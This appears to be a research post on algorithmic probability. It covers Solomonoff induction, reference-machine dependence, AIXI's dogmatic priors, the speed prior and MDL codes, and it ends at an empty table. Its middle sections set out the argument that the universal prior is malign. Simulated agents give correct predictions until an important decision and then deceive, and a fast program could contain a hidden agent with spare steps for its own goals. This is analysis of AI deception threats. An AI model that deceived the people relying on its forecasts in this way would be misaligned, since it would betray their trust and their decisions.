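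One commenter replied to Bushnaq that the longer program can also contain dead code, which leaves the ratio at 2^1000. This is correct if programs can have any length, and it answers the question in Bushnaq's title. Under Solomonoff's weights, the 2,000-bit versions of the short program together add very little to the weight of the original (less than 0.1% if the markers take 10 bits), so simplicity is not counted twice. Bushnaq was thinking of a uniform prior over all programs up to some huge length, such as 10^90 bytes. Under that limit, the longer program has less room for dead code and about 2^1000 times fewer versions than the short one, so the uniform prior gives nearly the same ratio as Solomonoff's.

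Another commenter noted that some decline of this kind is unavoidable. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so their average probability must fall at least exponentially to keep the total at or below 1.

The count assumes that the language lets programs contain unused bits with little overhead and that all programs of a given length are equally likely. Bushnaq wanted to know whether neural networks also come to prefer simple functions because more weight settings implement them. Both assumptions need separate evidence in the case of neural networks.

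### Why a uniform prior over functions teaches nothing

The effect of a uniform prior depends greatly on what it is uniform over. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, consider labelling a finite set of items after seeing the correct labels of some of them. If every labelling of the whole set is equally likely, no method does better than chance on the remaining items. With two labels, the expected error rate is exactly one half. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem.

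The proof is by counting. Ten items with two possible labels each have 1,024 possible labellings. Once nine labels are known, two labellings remain, one for each label of the tenth item. This is true whatever the nine labels were, so they carry no information about the tenth. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, but someone with a uniform prior over all histories of its colour would still think it as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

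This result does not apply to a uniform prior over programs, because some labellings have many more programs than others. "All items are blue" has a short core and so has many padded versions, while a labelling with no pattern has few because its core must be about as long as the full list of labels.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a method can beat chance under the universal prior, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. In their proof, a fixed number of items remain unlabelled while the total number grows. The method guesses 1 whenever every label it has seen is a 1. The probability that all the labels are 1 stays above some fixed positive number as the total grows, while labellings whose only exceptions are among the unlabelled items become very improbable.

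They call this result "extremely weak", since it guarantees an advantage over chance but not a large one. They also note that a non-uniform prior can still allow no learning if it has certain symmetries.

### The shortest program and the total weight

Solomonoff induction adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the data, so several longer programs can outweigh the shortest one. People often describe it as choosing only the shortest. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (Soares 2022) gives a small example of the difference. Suppose that one 4-bit program predicts a 0, three 5-bit programs predict a 1, and no other program matters. The total weight is 1/16, or 2/32, for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so Solomonoff induction gives 1 a probability of 60%, even though the shortest program predicts 0.

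Soares proposed measuring an object's complexity by the total weight of all the programs that produce it, as log₂ of 1 over the sum of 2^(−L), where L is each program's length in bits. Two 17-bit programs then count as much as one 16-bit program. His reason was that many programs contain arbitrary choices. For example, a program that draws a room has to put the zero point of its coordinates somewhere, such as the centre or a corner. Stating the choice makes each program longer, but all the choices work equally well, so it seems wrong to count the extra length as complexity.

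Commenters replied that the two measures can differ only by a constant. For finite strings they were right, by a result known as the coding theorem. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits it to Leonid Levin, with independent work by Gregory Chaitin. Let m(x) be the chance that a machine fed with coin flips prints exactly x and halts. Then

log₂(1/m(x)) ≤ K(x) ≤ log₂(1/m(x)) + c.

The first half holds because the shortest program for x contributes to m(x). To prove the second half, we run all programs in parallel and, for each string, keep a running total of the weight of the programs that have printed it. Whenever the total for x passes a larger power of one half, 2^(−k), we reserve a code word of k + 1 bits for x. The code words reserved for x have a total weight of at most m(x), so by the Kraft inequality there is room for all of them. The shortest is within two bits of log₂(1/m(x)),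 and adding a fixed decoder turns it into a program for x.

A string with a large number of long programs must also have a shorter one. For example, if 2^100 programs of 500 bits each print the same string, their total weight is 2^(−400), so the string must also have a program of about 400 bits plus a constant.

Soares accepted the correction but thought the constant might still matter. If it were 10 bits, which he called generous, the long programs together could have up to 1,024 times the weight of the shortest one. He argued that the laws of physics look like such a case, because any description of them requires many arbitrary conventions.

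The commenters' reply may also fail for functions, Soares's original subject. Leon Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, points out that the proof needs a running total for each object. This is easy for strings, because one can compare what two programs have printed. But no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function, since that could require checking infinitely many inputs. Lang concludes that the coding theorem probably fails for functions, unless someone finds a different proof. This matters for arguments about AI models because a trained model computes a function. Even if a great many programs compute that function, the coding theorem does not guarantee that a short one does.

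Prediction raises a further difficulty, because M covers all programs whose output begins with x, not just those that print x and halt. Part of the difference is trivial. If x is a string of n zeros, log₂(1/M(x)) stays below a constant because a very short program prints zeros forever, but a program that halts after n zeros also has to specify n. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* shows that K(x) exceeds log₂(1/M(x)) by at most the complexity of the length of x, plus a constant.

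A fairer comparison is with Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. In 1983, Péter Gács refuted Levin's conjecture that Km(x) and log₂(1/M(x)) differ by at most a constant. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* uses his result to show that the gap has no upper limit as strings get longer. The gap grows slowly, though. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives an upper bound on the gap, which is the complexity of the number log₂(1/M(x)) plus a constant. If that number is about a million, the gap is at most about 29 bits plus the constant.

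Replacing M(x) by 2^(−Km(x)), the weight of the shortest program alone, would not give consistent probabilities. Suppose that a 50-bit program prints 1,000 zeros. For most beginnings of this string, adding one more zero does not lengthen the shortest program, so the longer string has the same weight as the shorter one. This gives the next 0 a probability of 1, but a 1 also has positive weight, so the two probabilities add up to more than 1. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* proves that this happens at all but at most Km(x) of the steps, or at least 950 of the 1,000 in this example.

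### The choice of machine

Apart from the worry that some programs might simulate agents who try to manipulate the predictions, a main objection to the universal prior is that it depends on the reference machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers someone who has seen ten zeros in a row. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Suppose the lengths are 20 and 40 bits. The first program then has about a million times the weight of the second, and another zero is very likely. But one can design a "gruesome" machine on which the lengths are reversed, and its user would confidently expect a one. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's word "grue", for things that are green if seen before a certain time and blue otherwise.)

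The usual reply is that the difference disappears as data accumulate. The priors of any two universal machines dominate each other, so a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that their forecasts almost surely converge. When the data come from a deterministic program, switching machines changes the number of wrong guesses by at most a constant. Hutter concedes that predictions from short sequences "can be arbitrary". He suggests prepending all existing scientific knowledge to the data, which makes the sequence long and the forecasts less sensitive to the choice among reasonable machines.

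This reply is limited because convergence is only almost certain. Sterkenburg cites a proof that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their forecasts never agree. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the forecasts take to become close.

The reply fails altogether for agents that act on their predictions. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, uses a universal prior over environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule, such as "do nothing". The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but never rewards the agent again once it disobeys.

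Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the rule earns more than 0.01 on average. Leike and Hutter's construction can then make the agent about 99% sure that it is in the punishing environment. The agent expects less than 0.01 from disobeying the rule, so it obeys. While it obeys, the punishing environment looks exactly like the normal one, so the agent never finds evidence against its belief. A forecaster does not have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicts.

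AIXI can do worse than random guessing. If the rule is to predict every third bit correctly and get the others wrong, it scores one third. Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with a random key, so that an agent with a fixed lifespan has no reason to prefer one action over another. They conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of machine. Deliberate exploration helps, but the known method requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

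Nobody has found a satisfactory test for excluding such machines as unnatural. Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over universal machines that would give more weight to those that others can simulate with short programs, and proved that none exists. Another idea is to admit only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. But the standard machine must itself be chosen, and the test may still admit dogmatic priors. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the normal one, and the normal one needs few extra bits to simulate the dogmatic one if the rule is simple.

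### Whether the universal prior justifies Occam's razor

Supporters of Solomonoff induction often say that it justifies Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, because it gives shorter programs more weight and provably learns to predict. Sterkenburg argues that the proof depends on dominance rather than on this preference for simplicity. Dominance requires only that every computable process have some positive weight. If the process μ that generates the data has weight w, the total loss exceeds that of predicting with μ itself by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however the weight was chosen.

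Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem that any universal prior obtained by feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine can also be obtained by feeding biased flips to a suitable universal machine, and vice versa. This holds even though a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone when the coin is biased. If the coin gives a one 90% of the time, a program of ten ones has a probability of 35%, while a program of three zeros has a probability of 0.1%.

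Hutter's partial answer is that the simplicity prior 2^(−K(μ)) gives error bounds at least as good, up to a constant, as those of any other prior that a short program can compute or approximate from below. But "short" and "simple" are again relative to the chosen machine. Sterkenburg adds that every computable forecaster matches some code, and so favors whatever is simple in that code. Advice to prefer simplicity therefore has no content until someone specifies the code.

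Lang defends Occam's razor by the counting argument instead. He assumes that our world's history is the output of a randomly chosen program, and derives that histories with short descriptions are more likely. The derivation is sound, but the razor then depends on an assumption about how the world arose and on a choice of machine. Lang regards the assumption as "just a useful model", partly because the dependence on the machine seems unnatural to him. Anyone who applies the argument to neural networks must similarly assume that training selects functions roughly as coin flips select programs.

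### Approximating an uncomputable ideal

The error bound guarantees success on every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can match this. Given any computable forecaster, a program can generate a sequence by running the forecaster at each step and writing down the bit to which the forecaster assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is therefore computable, but the forecaster never assigns the correct next bit a probability above one half.

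One can still approximate M(x) from below, much as one approximates K from above. The forecasts are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such numbers. Sterkenburg explains that estimates of this ratio converge, but that a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Solomonoff thought the ideal could nevertheless serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods.

Neth argues that this defence conflicts with the reply about the choice of machine. That reply depends on convergence, which requires each prior to give positive probability to everything that the other does. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may exclude different ones. For example, a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros, and after a million zeros it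 still gives the next bit a 50% chance of being zero. Another computable prior might by then give a zero a probability close to 1. The two need never agree, and Neth cites a theorem by which a prior in this position must give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

A defender could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences. That would restore convergence, but it would also rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. A referee suggested to Neth that an agent might hold the uncomputable prior as its real beliefs and use approximations only for calculation. Neth doubts this is possible, since a physical agent can probably only represent and act on a computable prior.

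Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction gives much guidance even to someone who accepts it as the gold standard. For any computable method of prediction, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Calling a neural network an approximate Solomonoff inductor therefore implies nothing about which functions the network will learn, unless one also specifies the machine and how close the approximation is.

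## Running time, the speed prior and the claim that the universal prior is malign

Solomonoff induction gives a program the same weight whether it finishes in a second or in 10^100 years. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which Kolmogorov called an "important disadvantage" of his definition in 1965. He wrote that some objects have very low complexity, but their short programs all need computations "of a thoroughly unreal duration". He planned to study how the length of the shortest program depends on the time allowed, and computer scientists have since built a theory of this trade-off. Alignment researchers also care about running time because a short program with unlimited time can simulate a whole universe, whose inhabitants might try to manipulate Solomonoff induction's predictions.

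### Charging for time

The simplest remedy is to limit the running time. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It never increases as t grows, and it equals K(x) once t is large enough.

A string's complexity can be much higher with a deadline than without one. Consider the first million-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no program of 999,000 bits or fewer prints within 2^1000 steps. Such a string exists because there are fewer programs of that length than million-bit strings. With a deadline of 2^1000 steps, its complexity exceeds 999,000 bits by definition. Without the deadline, a program of perhaps 10,000 bits can find and print it by running every program of up to 999,000 bits for 2^1000 steps, which takes about 2^1,000,000 steps in total.

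Leonid Levin's measure, written Kt(x) without the raised t, needs no deadline. It is the smallest possible value of

length of the program + log₂(running time),

with the logarithm rounded up. For the string above, the 10,000-bit program costs about 1,010,000 bits by this measure. A program that simply contains the string and prints it costs little more than 1,000,000, so it is the better description.

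Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt. This rate is natural because an extra bit of program length also doubles the work of finding the program. Suppose all programs run in parallel, and each program of L bits gets a share 2^(−L) of the time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^L × t total steps. For the first program to output x, this total is about 2^Kt(x). Kt therefore measures the work of both finding and running a program.

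Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior assigns probabilities using a penalty of this kind. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes it as penalising a program for the logarithm of its running time as well as its length. A program of L bits that runs for t steps therefore has a weight of 2^(−L)/t. Suppose that a 50-bit program takes 2^60 steps and an 80-bit program takes 2^20. The universal prior gives the 50-bit program about a billion times more weight. The speed prior gives the 80-bit program 1,024 times more weight, because its total penalty is 100 bits and the 50-bit program's is 110.

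This weakens the guarantee of accuracy. For a sequence that a 1,000-bit program prints, the limit on wrong guesses rises from 1,000 to 1,000 plus the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time so far. The limit is 1,050 after 2^50 steps and keeps growing without end as the program runs.

Unlike K, both K^t and Kt can be computed by running every candidate program for a limited time, but this takes far too long. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what is known about faster methods. If secure one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can decide whether K^t(x) is below a given threshold. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Nobody has proved that Kt is hard to compute, but Oliveira proved in 2019 that this is true of a version that lets programs flip coins.

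### What a time limit breaks

If a universal machine is fed random bits and stopped after t steps, its outputs follow a time-bounded universal distribution. Goldberg and colleagues show that this distribution keeps one important property of the universal prior. It dominates every process that a short program can simulate quickly, provided that the universal machine gets somewhat more time than the process. Other theorems about the universal prior fail under a time limit, or hold only under conditions that would make cryptography impossible.

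The most important loss is symmetry of information. Without a deadline,

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x),

up to an error on the order of the logarithm of the strings' length. One can therefore describe a pair by describing either string first and then the other with its help, at nearly the same total cost. It follows that x conveys as much information about y as y does about x.

One half of the equation is easy, because a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y prints the pair. To prove the other half, let K(x,y) be n and list all pairs of strings that have programs of at most n bits. Suppose about 2^m of these pairs start with x. Specifying y's position among them takes m bits, so K(y|x) is at most about m. The whole list has at most about 2^n pairs, so at most about 2^(n−m) strings can each come first in that many pairs. Specifying x's position among those strings takes n − m bits,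 so the two positions together take n bits. But making the list means running up to 2^n programs, so neither description is useful when running time is limited.

If factoring is hard, the product of two large primes conveys less usable information about the primes than the primes do about the product. Let x be a pair of random 1,000-digit primes and y their product. A short program quickly computes y from x. Given unlimited time, a short program can also find x from y by trying all possible factors. With a realistic deadline, any program that finds x from y must be long, because if 30 bits were enough, one could factor most such numbers by trying all the 30-bit programs.

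Goldberg and colleagues report that some time-bounded forms of symmetry of information are provably false. Whether others hold depends on open questions such as P versus NP and whether one-way functions exist. This matters for prediction because a possible continuation y of the data x can be scored either by how much it adds to the description of the data, K(x,y) − K(x), or by the length of its shortest description given the data, K(y|x). The two scores nearly agree when running time is unlimited, but they may differ when it is bounded.

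By the coding theorem, a string with many long programs also has a short one. This too is in doubt when programs must finish quickly, because the proof runs all programs in parallel. Nobody has proved an equally good theorem for fast programs that may flip coins, covering every distribution that a fast program can sample, though one does hold if the encoder and the decoder share a random string. So even if many fast programs print x, there may be no short program that prints x fast.

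Computing the forecasts is harder still. Goldberg and colleagues present a theorem by Hirahara and Nanashima about a time-bounded form of Solomonoff induction. The theorem assumes an efficient algorithm that, for every string x, finds a number between K(x) and K^t(x), give or take a logarithmic term. Under that assumption, forecasting is efficient for every sequence generated by a short, fast random program. In a simplified version, the number of observations needed is proportional to s/(ε²δ), where s is the length of the program, ε is the error tolerated in each forecast and δ is the share of forecasts that may exceed that error. For a 1,000-bit program with ε and δ both 0.1, the number is a million times a constant. The assumption would also rule out one-way functions, so the theorem applies only if much of today's cryptography is insecure.

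### Agents inside the programs

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior is "malign". He meant that agents with goals of their own may control a large part of its predictions. Xu developed the argument, which has four premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes in which reasoning agents evolve.
2. Some of these agents work out that their universe is a short program, that it therefore contributes to the universal prior, and which events in it are likely to serve as output.
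3. They use those events to send correct predictions of another world's data until someone there relies on the prior for an important decision, and then send whatever serves their own goals.
4. At that moment, the programs that contain such agents have at least a substantial fraction of the weight of the honest hypothesis, which predicts the data by describing their real source.

If all four are true, anyone who relies on the universal prior for an important decision gives these agents some control over it.

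Xu uses an imaginary programming language, python^10, to make more plausible the seemingly absurd idea that simulating a foreign universe could be the shortest way to predict something. Python^10 ignores every character outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times. The shortest version of nearly every program is therefore an ordinary Python program in quotation marks, together with the command that executes quoted text. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest way to make a prediction may be to simulate a universe that is simpler than ours and contains agents who simulate ours.

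### What the bits have to show

The fourth premise compares lengths. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 500 bits to state the laws and starting conditions of our universe and 300 more to locate a particular camera in it and read off its data, for a total of 800 bits. (Picking one atom out of 10^80 takes 266 bits.)

For the agents' universe, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules take as little as 6 bytes in a suitable programming language. Xu guesses 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads off the output. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

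The agents must also choose whose data to predict. If they spread their efforts over all possible data streams as the honest hypotheses do, ours would receive a share of 2^(−800). Their hypothesis would then take 928 bits in total, 128 more than the honest one, because it must also specify their universe. But they can ignore streams that no one uses for important decisions, which reduces the total. Their hypothesis gets more weight than the honest one if this saves more than 128 bits.

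| | Honest hypothesis | Agents who save 40 bits | Agents who save 200 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' universe and output rule | none | 128 | 128 |
| Singling out our data | 800 | 760 | 600 |
| Total | 800 | 888 | 728 |

The honest hypothesis has 2^88 times the agents' weight in the middle column, but the agents have 2^72 times its weight in the last column.

Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine on which the agents' own universe is short, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these guesses are worth 30 to 40 bits, which is too little here, but Xu still thinks the agents probably control a "non-trivial fraction" of the prior. Xu estimates that the facts that single out an important decision made with this prior take at least a megabyte, while a universe with agents takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes. This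 comparison is inconclusive because the honest hypothesis and the agents both have to account for most of that megabyte, and the agents gain an advantage only from the part they can specify in fewer bits than the honest hypothesis.

That part could well exceed 40 bits. Almost none of the places in our universe where data could be read contain a camera that anyone uses for predictions. The honest hypothesis needs enough bits to pick out the camera from all these places, while the agents only have to choose among the few that matter to them. The argument depends mainly on how many of the 300 bits for specifying the location the agents avoid, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

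The error bounds for Solomonoff induction limit the number of wrong guesses, but they may not protect the forecaster, because the agents can save their false predictions for the decisions that matter. One false prediction may be enough if its results are irreversible.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is the most secure, though it too is partly a guess. Simple rules can produce rich behaviour. For example, in HighLife, a variant of the Game of Life, a pattern of 12 cells copies itself. But the step from that to intelligent life within an 8-by-8 square is speculation, as Xu more or less admits.

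The second premise is more doubtful. On a machine with separate tapes for working and for output, the simulated universe exists on the working tapes, and nothing there depends on what the machine prints. The agents could learn all of their physics without learning which events become output. If the machine has 40 output instructions, and each may print 0, print 1 or do nothing, there are 3^40 possible output rules. The agents would need about 63 bits of information to identify the right one.

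Defenders can answer that the agents do not need to know the exact rule, because they can send the same message through many channels, starting with those that are simplest to describe. The honest hypothesis also needs an output rule that happens to match the camera, and the camera's builders did not design it to be easy to find. Xu considers a related worry, that the simplest channels begin at time zero, long before any agents exist. Specifying a later start adds little to the length of a description, because many huge numbers have short descriptions, and the honest hypothesis has to start late too.

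The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the agents decide for themselves when to lie, so the lie adds no length. The third premise would be open to objection if the program itself had to specify when to start lying, because a program that predicts correctly for a million steps and then lies would then be longer than one that never lies.

The agents' motives are harder to predict. The universal prior ignores computation time, but the agents would need computing resources to simulate other universes in enough detail to find the important decisions, and they might have better uses for those resources. Agents from different universes also want different things, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe may dominate any given decision. If 100 universes were evenly matched, each could act with a probability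 of 1%, which would reduce its weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

Xu also suggests that a forecaster could defend against this by letting precise details of local history determine the reference machine. Agents who could not reproduce that history would not know which version of the prior they had to influence, and would lose the advantage of concentrating on versions that favour them. The defence fails if some of them can simulate the history with little computation, or if they coordinate across universes.

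### Which measure the argument needs

The argument depends on algorithmic probability with no limit on computation. Shannon entropy could not replace algorithmic probability, because entropy gives no weight to any particular hypothesis. Surprisal applies to single hypotheses, but calculating it requires choosing a prior first, and the argument is about what a particular prior contains.

The argument that the prior is malign would not work if we counted functions or sequences either. If every continuation of the data is equally likely, the next 1,000 bits that the agents prefer have probability 2^(−1000), the same as any other 1,000 bits. The agents matter under the universal prior only because a short program leads to them. They would also matter if we counted padded programs of a fixed length, since that gives nearly the same weights as the universal prior.

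In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond this prior. She thinks it threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can reason about which simple universes would contain civilisations that simulate it. Such an AI has to explain why it sees the world from its particular position as well as how the world works. The hypothesis that someone is simulating its point of view could explain that position in fewer bits than a description of where the AI is located in a physical universe. This is the same saving as in the table, but the AI gets it by reasoning, without running the other universe.

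Another commenter doubted that any argument of this kind would make a sensible reasoner more than 95% confident. He proposed that an AI should stop and ask for guidance when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act, while one that tolerated some conflict would act on the simulation hypothesis, because it would consider that hypothesis astronomically more probable. She describes her argument as informal and still in need of a mathematical treatment. The argument also assumes that the AI discounts such hypotheses only for their length, which depends on how the AI is designed.

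### Whether a speed prior removes the problem

The agents' universe has to run for a very long time before they can start to predict, because they must first evolve, discover their physics and simulate other universes. A strict time limit that expires before then excludes them completely.

The speed prior's penalty is less severe because it grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so even 10^90 steps add just 299 bits. The honest hypothesis also incurs this penalty if it simulates our whole universe. In the last column of the table, the agents are ahead by 72 bits, so they lose their lead only if their program takes more than 2^72 times as many steps as the honest one. That is quite possible, since their program has to compute everything else that happens in their universe as well as the simulation of ours.

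A fast local model would probably beat both. If the honest simulation takes 2^300 steps, its total penalty under the speed prior is 1,100 bits. A cruder model of the camera and its surroundings might be 1,000 bits long and take 2^40 steps, for a total penalty of 1,040 bits. The speed prior therefore favours the kind of approximation scientists and engineers use. Xu concludes only that the speed prior might reduce the agents' influence, since a universe with very fast agents could still dominate. The speed prior also does not protect against the kind of AI that Kosoy describes, which can reason about other universes without simulating them.

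A stricter penalty on computation raises the question of whether minimal circuits can be deceptive. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines its input bits by a fixed rule such as AND, OR or NOT. It has no loops, so a short instruction cannot produce a long computation, and the number of gates limits both the length of the circuit's description and the amount of computation it does. One might expect the smallest circuit for a task to contain no agent with goals of its own, because the gates used for the agent's scheming would be wasted.

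Evan Hubinger has argued that even very fast programs could be malign, because a fast program may run parts that are not as fast as possible. Xu summarises the argument with a program that classifies data by first searching for a neural network and then using it. Suppose that finding a network that answers in 10 steps takes 1,000 steps of search, while finding one that answers in 50 takes only 200. Producing a single answer then takes 1,010 steps in total with the faster network and 250 with the slower one, so a penalty on total time favours the program with the slower network. That network has 40 more steps than the task requires and could use them to pursue some other goal.

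The example shows that a penalty on the whole program does not guarantee that each of its parts is efficient. It gives no reason to expect that the spare steps would serve a hostile goal. The penalty also favours the faster network, which has no slack, if the program uses the same network many times. For 100 answers, the program takes 2,000 steps in total with the faster network and 5,200 with the slower one.

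## The minimum description length principle

Solomonoff induction weighs every program, so nobody can carry it out, and versions with a time limit are still far too slow. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed an alternative that statisticians could calculate, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Under MDL, a statistician chooses the explanation that permits the shortest description of the data. The statistician writes the descriptions in a code built from a list of candidate explanations, and can work out their lengths by hand in small cases.

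The minimum description length principle is based on the idea that any regularity in data can be used to compress it, so the more someone can compress the data, the more they have learned about it. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with the example of fitting a curve to n points. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through every point, but it takes n coefficients to describe and usually predicts new points badly. A straight line takes only two coefficients, but the description must then include large errors. The total description is usually shortest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

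A "model" in this literature is a family of distributions, such as those for coins of every possible bias. Each distribution has a matching code, in which the length of an outcome's codeword is the outcome's surprisal. *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that a family has no such code until someone decides how to use its members.

### Three codes for a family

Rissanen's original method was the two-part code. It first names a member H of the family and then gives the data D in the code that matches H. One picks the H that minimises

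L(H) + log₂(1/P(D|H)).

The second term is the surprisal of the data under H. The first depends on a code for the hypotheses, which someone has to design. Grünwald reports that for many families of hypotheses, almost any code works in the long run, provided the code doesn't change as the data grow. If one of the candidates generates the data, the method eventually finds it. But with little data, the choice of code can decide the result.

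Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) avoids naming a member. Ideally, every possible data set x would get the length that its own best-fitting member gives it, log₂(1/P(x|θ̂(x))), where θ̂(x) is the parameter that fits x best. No code can do this, because the probabilities P(x|θ̂(x)) add up to more than 1. Dividing by their sum solves the problem:

P_NML(x) = P(x|θ̂(x)) / Σ P(y|θ̂(y)), where y runs over all possible data sets.

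The length of x is then its ideal length plus log₂ of the sum. This extra amount, called the regret, is the same for every data set. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret. NML's probabilities add up to 1 and another distribution's can't add up to more, so any other distribution gives at least one data set a lower probability than NML does and has a larger regret for that data set.

Grünwald interprets the sum as a measure of how many distributions in a family can be distinguished using the data. For a family of M distributions, the sum equals M minus the total of each member's chance of producing data that look as if they came from another member. The logarithm of the sum is called the complexity of the family. Two families with the same number of parameters can differ in complexity. Grünwald describes an experiment on two formulas for how bright a light appears, each with two free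 parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, but Stevens's formula fitted 67% of them better because it is flexible enough to fit more patterns.

The complexity can also be infinite, even for a family as simple as bell curves with a fixed width and an unknown centre. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe a fix that gives some parameter values more weight than others. They call these weights a "luckiness function" because the code is shorter if the data happen to suit them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that NML is also impractical for large neural networks, because it requires finding the best-fitting network for every possible data set.

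Researchers who work with neural networks therefore tend to use the prequential code. It encodes each item with the distribution learned from the items before it:

L(x₁…xₙ) = Σ log₂(1/P(xᵢ | θ̂(x₁…xᵢ₋₁))).

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the code with a sender and a receiver who agree in advance on a network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. The receiver decodes some labels, trains the network on them, and uses the trained network to decode the next ones. The receiver therefore ends up with the same network as the sender without being sent the weights. The code's regret, which is its length minus the length of the labels when encoded with the final network, is also related to how well the network handles new data.

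If the learning rule used only the observed frequencies, two tails in a row would give heads a probability of zero, and a head on the third flip would take infinitely many bits to encode. Laplace's rule avoids this by setting the probability of heads to (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). Under this rule, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and takes 3.58 bits.

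### Seventy heads in a hundred flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 flips, and the candidate models are a fair coin and the family of all biased coins. A code based on the fair coin uses 100 bits for any sequence of 100 flips. A code based on the best-fitting coin, which has a 70% chance of heads, uses 88.1 bits for this sequence. A description that uses the biased family also needs extra bits because the bias isn't known in advance.

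| Code | Bits above the best-fitting coin | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin | 11.9 | 100.0 |
| Two-part, bias chosen from 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9 | 3.2 | 91.3 |
| Two-part, number of heads from 0 to 100 | 6.7 | 94.8 |
| Two-part, bias to six decimal places | 19.9 | 108.1 |
| NML | 3.7 | 91.9 |
| Prequential, Laplace's rule | 3.1 | 91.3 |

Five of the codes describe the same flips with the same family, but the fair coin wins under the one that states the bias to six decimal places. That precision is wasteful because 100 flips can hardly distinguish coins with such similar biases. Even using a bias of 0.71 instead of 0.70 would lengthen the description of the flips by only 0.03 bits. The fair coin wins under any two-part code that gives equal lengths to more than about 3,700 values of the bias.

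The choice of code also matters when both codes look sensible. With 64 heads, NML takes 98.0 bits and favours the biased family, whereas the code that states the number of heads takes 100.9 bits and favours the fair coin.

Grünwald suggests stating each parameter with a precision of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 flips. Each parameter then takes about ½ log₂ n bits, or 3.3 bits here. For well-behaved families with few parameters compared with the amount of data, well-designed codes of all three kinds come within a constant of this figure. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, but singular learning theory offers a replacement formula for them.

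The nine-value code beats NML in the table only because 0.7 happens to be one of its values. With 75 heads, the nine-value code takes 85.2 bits and NML takes 84.9. With 100 heads, they take 18.4 and 3.7 bits. NML takes slightly more bits on data that suit the nine-value code, but it has a guarantee that holds for all data.

The statistician must choose the code before seeing the flips. After seeing them, anyone could design a code in which "1" stands for this sequence and claim to have compressed 100 flips into one bit.

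### What the lengths measure

Every total in the table is a surprisal under a distribution built from a chosen family. The complexity term adds a kind of count. For 100 flips, the sum in the NML formula is about 13.2, as if the family contained about 13 coins that one could tell apart using the data. MDL therefore uses probabilistic information and something close to combinatorial information. It involves no universal machine, and the lengths are easy to compute for families like this one.

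MDL can find only the regularities that the chosen model family can express. Rissanen accepted this limitation. In his view, calling data noisy means only that the current model cannot compress them further, though another model might.

He also rejected the assumption that any of the models is true. Grünwald defends the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, not a claim about how the world works, in reply to critics who object that such models are of little use in a complex world. Suppose the true curve is exponential and the candidates are polynomials, none of which is exactly right. With little data, MDL picks a low-degree polynomial. As data accumulate, it picks higher degrees, and the chosen curves approach the true one.

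| | Solomonoff induction | Bayesian model choice | MDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
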